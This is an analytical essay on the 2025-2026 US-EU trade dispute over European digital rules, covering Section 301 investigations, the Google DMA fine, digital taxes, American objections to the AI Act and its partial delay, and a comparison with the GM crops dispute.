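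In December USTR, the US trade office, threatened European services as well as goods. In a social media post about European taxes and rules for technology companies, it named firms that had long sold freely in the United States and said that American law permits "fees or restrictions on foreign services" (Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax*). One was the French developer Mistral AI, so a dispute over taxes and platforms could have deprived Europe's best-known AI company of its American customers. A day earlier, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had said that the rules were "democratically adopted" (TMTPost's *U.S. Threatens to Use 'Every Tool' Against EU Digital Tax*).

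In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs that Trump had imposed under emergency powers. USTR had said it would use Section 301 to deal with many of the same issues, according to the law firm Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigations* (2026). In March USTR opened one set of cases on excess manufacturing capacity in 16 economies, including the EU, and another on goods made with forced labour.

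That month the US ambassador to the EU, Andrew Puzder, urged the EU to reopen talks on trade barriers, meaning the DMA and the DSA. According to the law firm Steptoe's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*, the European Parliament then attached conditions to the Turnberry deal and later softened them. The version the EU approved in June lapses in December 2029, and the EU can suspend it if the United States has not met its commitments by the end of 2026.

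Also in June, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on goods from EU countries that planned new digital services taxes (Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*). USTR had investigated such taxes in 2019 but suspended its retaliation while governments negotiated a global tax agreement, which they have not yet concluded, according to ITIF's *Administration Should Do the Same for Digital Protectionism* (2026). ITIF, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, is a Washington think tank that wants a tougher American response to foreign digital rules.

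### The investigation that Trump announced in July

On 21 July, 25 Republican members of Congress wrote to Trump urging him to act against EU tech rules. They focused on the DMA (Foo, 2026, *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*) but also objected to the DSA (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*). They complained that the DMA covered Apple, Meta and Amazon but not the Chinese retailers Temu and AliExpress. They also expected the Commission to bring Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses under the law. This is where the DMA comes closest to AI, because those businesses rent out computing power for AI and sell access to models. The lawmakers wanted a Section 301 case if talks did not "deliver quickly".

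Two days later the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA for steering users of its search engine and app store towards its own services. Jamieson Greer, who heads USTR, complained in *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026) that the EU's fines on Google added up to more than 2% of the EU's budget, and said that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire". He named the DMA but not the AI Act. The fine also upset a "digital dialogue" that the two sides had begun weeks before. Critics saw that dialogue as a privileged channel for Washington to lobby against EU rules, according to Euronews' *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says* (2026).

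On 24 July Trump announced an immediate investigation into what he called the robbing of American companies. He predicted "a substantial TARIFF" and said the fines would be "entirely reversed" (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). The Commission responded that it would talk to the United States to calm the dispute (Euronews, *EU seeks dialogue with US as tensions rise after Google fine*, 2026).

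Trump's post did not itself open a case. USTR would normally have to publish a notice, define the scope, take comments and perhaps hold hearings before deciding on tariffs. It had not begun those steps by 27 July, according to *Google Fined €890 Million by the EU* (2026), a note from the market research firm TrendForce, and it was unclear whether a case would cover only Google's fine, the whole DMA or other digital rules as well.

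The next American demand came on 14 August, when Puzder called on the EU to bring two laws on environmental and human rights standards in supply chains into line with the trade deal. His government threatened "any actions necessary" if the EU did not address its concerns (CTV News' *EU pushes back as US revives trade pressure on bloc*). The United States could cite a written European promise on these laws, but had none on digital rules. The Commission replied that its regulatory autonomy was not up for negotiation, according to S&P Global's *US seeks further changes to EU due diligence law* (2026).

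There is no sign that the digital case formally opened in the autumn. USTR's *Press Releases* from 18 September to 6 November do not announce it, though they list a hearing in a Section 301 case about what Germany pays for medicines. In October USTR was examining whether the EU's carbon import tax harms American producers (Law360's *USTR Probes EU Carbon Tax's Impact On US Trade*). In late November it ruled against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity and proposed a 15% tariff on EU goods, with comments due by 5 January 2027 (Financial News' *USTR proposes 15% tariff on EU goods* (2026)).

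The trade analyst Sam Lowe expects more threats and duties while so many investigations remain unfinished. Lowe (2026), in *Notes from Washington (and other trade-related irritations)*, calls the EU a favourite target of Trump's anger, particularly when it talks about taxing American technology firms. He does not mention the AI Act.

### The American complaint about the AI Act

American officials have objected to European AI rules directly, but without the tariff threats they attached to fines and taxes. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation of the AI sector" could kill the industry. That April, Bloomberg reported that the US mission to the EU had written to the Commission and several European governments to oppose the draft code of practice for general-purpose models, which sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. The Commission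 published the code in July 2025 anyway. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, while Meta refused. Because most of the leading American companies have accepted the code, Washington has a harder time calling it an attack on them.

Nagrath made the fullest American case against the Act for ITIF in September 2026, arguing that the burden falls mostly on American firms because they supply most of the products the Act regulates. Of the 12 developers that have probably trained a model above the EU's threshold for systemic risk, seven are American and one is European. American firms also supply many of the high-risk systems. Palantir, for example, sells software to police forces in Denmark, Germany and the Netherlands, and 13 of the 20 main suppliers of AI for European health care are based in the United States. Nagrath fears that the fines will discourage American investment while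 Chinese rivals with few European customers avoid the cost.

ITIF had already set out a possible Section 301 case against the DMA in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) and welcomed Trump's announcement in *Trump Administration Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026). On the AI Act, Nagrath makes a milder request for simpler European rules and closer cooperation with Washington.

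The Commission generally answers such complaints by saying that its digital rules target no country and aim at fair competition. This is true of the AI Act's text, which gives a French or Chinese developer that crosses the threshold for systemic risk the same duties as an American one. By Nagrath's count, four of the 12 developers are outside both the United States and Europe. The fines she cites are maximums, and the highest, 7% of turnover, applies to banned uses of AI. The limit for general-purpose models is lower, and the Commission had not fined any of their providers by early December.

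A neutrally worded law can still affect companies unequally, and European legislators knew which companies led the field. But Nagrath's evidence mainly shows that American companies dominate the European market. In Germany, more than 76% of the companies that use AI rely on American models, while 2% rely on DeepSeek and 1% on Alibaba's Qwen. Chinese developers avoid the cost of complying with the Act because they earn little in Europe, and one that won many customers there would have to comply too.

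Section 301 lets the US government act against foreign practices it considers "unreasonable", even without proof of discrimination, so it could cover a law that treats every company alike. The July announcement followed a fine, so a large penalty on OpenAI or Anthropic over their testing incidents would probably bring the AI Act into the dispute.

### Why the EU delayed part of the AI Act

The EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems by up to sixteen months, and some people suspect it did so under American pressure. The timing is consistent with this. The Commission ruled out any pause on 4 July 2025, three weeks before the Turnberry deal, but proposed one on 19 November, six weeks after the new American demands. The Financial Times reported in November that the Commission had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act.

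The timing also fits domestic causes. On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, the chip equipment maker ASML and Mistral, published a letter asking for a two-year pause. The technical standards would have been late regardless of who was US president.

The EU's choice of which rules to change suggests that domestic lobbying had more influence than American pressure. The American letter of April 2025 was about general-purpose models, and the EU kept the duties for those models on schedule. It also kept enforcing the DMA, the law that drew the strongest American threats after digital taxes. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, which many European manufacturers, banks and employers wanted to avoid. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Nagrath's examples show that American suppliers of high-risk systems also gain from the delay, and American companies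 lobby in Brussels themselves.

American pressure has some influence inside the Commission. According to Euronews, Šefčovič argued in 2025 for postponing an antitrust fine on Google, but the Commission imposed it. The clearest concessions have been on environmental rules, where European companies and foreign governments both wanted looser rules. The EU scaled back its corporate sustainability laws after objections from businesses and from governments including the United States and Qatar, according to Euronext's *US raises pressure on EU to deliver non-tariff trade commitments*. The AI delay looks similar. Late standards and European lobbying are enough to explain it, and American pressure may have made it easier to agree on.

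### How the pace and means differ from the GM dispute

In the dispute over GM crops, the United States complained to the WTO and waited for a ruling. It had a legal reason to wait. After the EU challenged Section 301, a US trade law, the WTO adopted a ruling in 2000 that let the United States keep the law because it had promised not to declare a breach of WTO rules before a WTO panel did. The United States has since dropped that restraint. In 2020 a panel found that its Section 301 tariffs on China broke WTO rules, but the United States appealed to an Appellate Body that could no longer hear the case, so the ruling never took effect.

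Section 301 cases now move much faster than the GM case did. USTR took about four months to go from opening the forced-labour cases to announcing tariffs, and less than nine months to reach its findings in the manufacturing cases, which it announced on 11 March (USTR 2026).

| Case | Opened | Finding | American measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM crops, at the WTO | May 2003 | September 2006 | None |
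| Brazil, partly over digital trade | July 2025 | June 2026 | Proposed in June 2026 |
| Forced labour, about 60 trading partners | March 2026 | By July 2026 | Tariffs of at least 10% |
| Excess manufacturing capacity, 14 economies | March 2026 | November 2026 | 15% tariff proposed for the EU |

The WTO panel took three years, and that time helped to calm the GM dispute. Even Section 301 leaves some time to bargain. Transport Topics' *Trump threatens EU tariffs after Google fine* reports that the case Trump announced in July would take months and that opponents have already begun to challenge the forced-labour tariffs in court.

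Unilateral tariffs also remove the outside judge. In the GM crops dispute, the EU could satisfy that judge's ruling while keeping its law. Under Section 301, USTR itself investigates, decides whether the foreign rule is unreasonable and judges whether a concession is enough, so a government that offers partial changes can't know whether USTR will accept them. No arbitrator limits the size of the retaliation either. A 100% tariff on all of a country's goods, for example, would not be tied to what a digital tax costs American companies.

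Tariffs of this kind are also only loosely connected to the rules that supposedly justify them. The United States first imposed tariffs on the EU under emergency powers, then over forced labour, and now proposes a 15% tariff, the rate agreed at Turnberry, over excess manufacturing capacity. Repealing the DMA would remove none of these grounds. A tariff threat gives a government a reason to change a rule only if the change would remove the tariff, so tariffs whose justification keeps shifting are a weak way to change European digital law. The Commission has focused instead on the total tariff rate. *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ* (Gaveas, 2026) reports that in November the Commission rejected the American findings on excess capacity and told Washington to respect the agreed 15% ceiling.

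The EU could also respond without the WTO. It could suspend the trade deal, or use a law in force since December 2023 to restrict trade, including in services, with a country that uses economic pressure to change EU policy. The GM dispute never reached the point where both sides could retaliate. If the United States charged fees on European services and the EU limited American cloud companies, the dispute would affect AI even if it had started over a rule that wasn't about AI.

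Smaller countries are less able to resist this pressure. In June 2026 USTR found that Brazil's practices on digital trade and electronic payments, among others, were unreasonable (USTR, 2026). At a hearing in April, Greer said he hoped for "outcomes" on digital rules from South Korea and Australia as well as the EU (The Korea Times, 2026). South Korea has already promised in its trade deal not to discriminate against American companies in its digital services policy. It did so before anyone had tested whether the promise applies to its AI Basic Act, which requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative.
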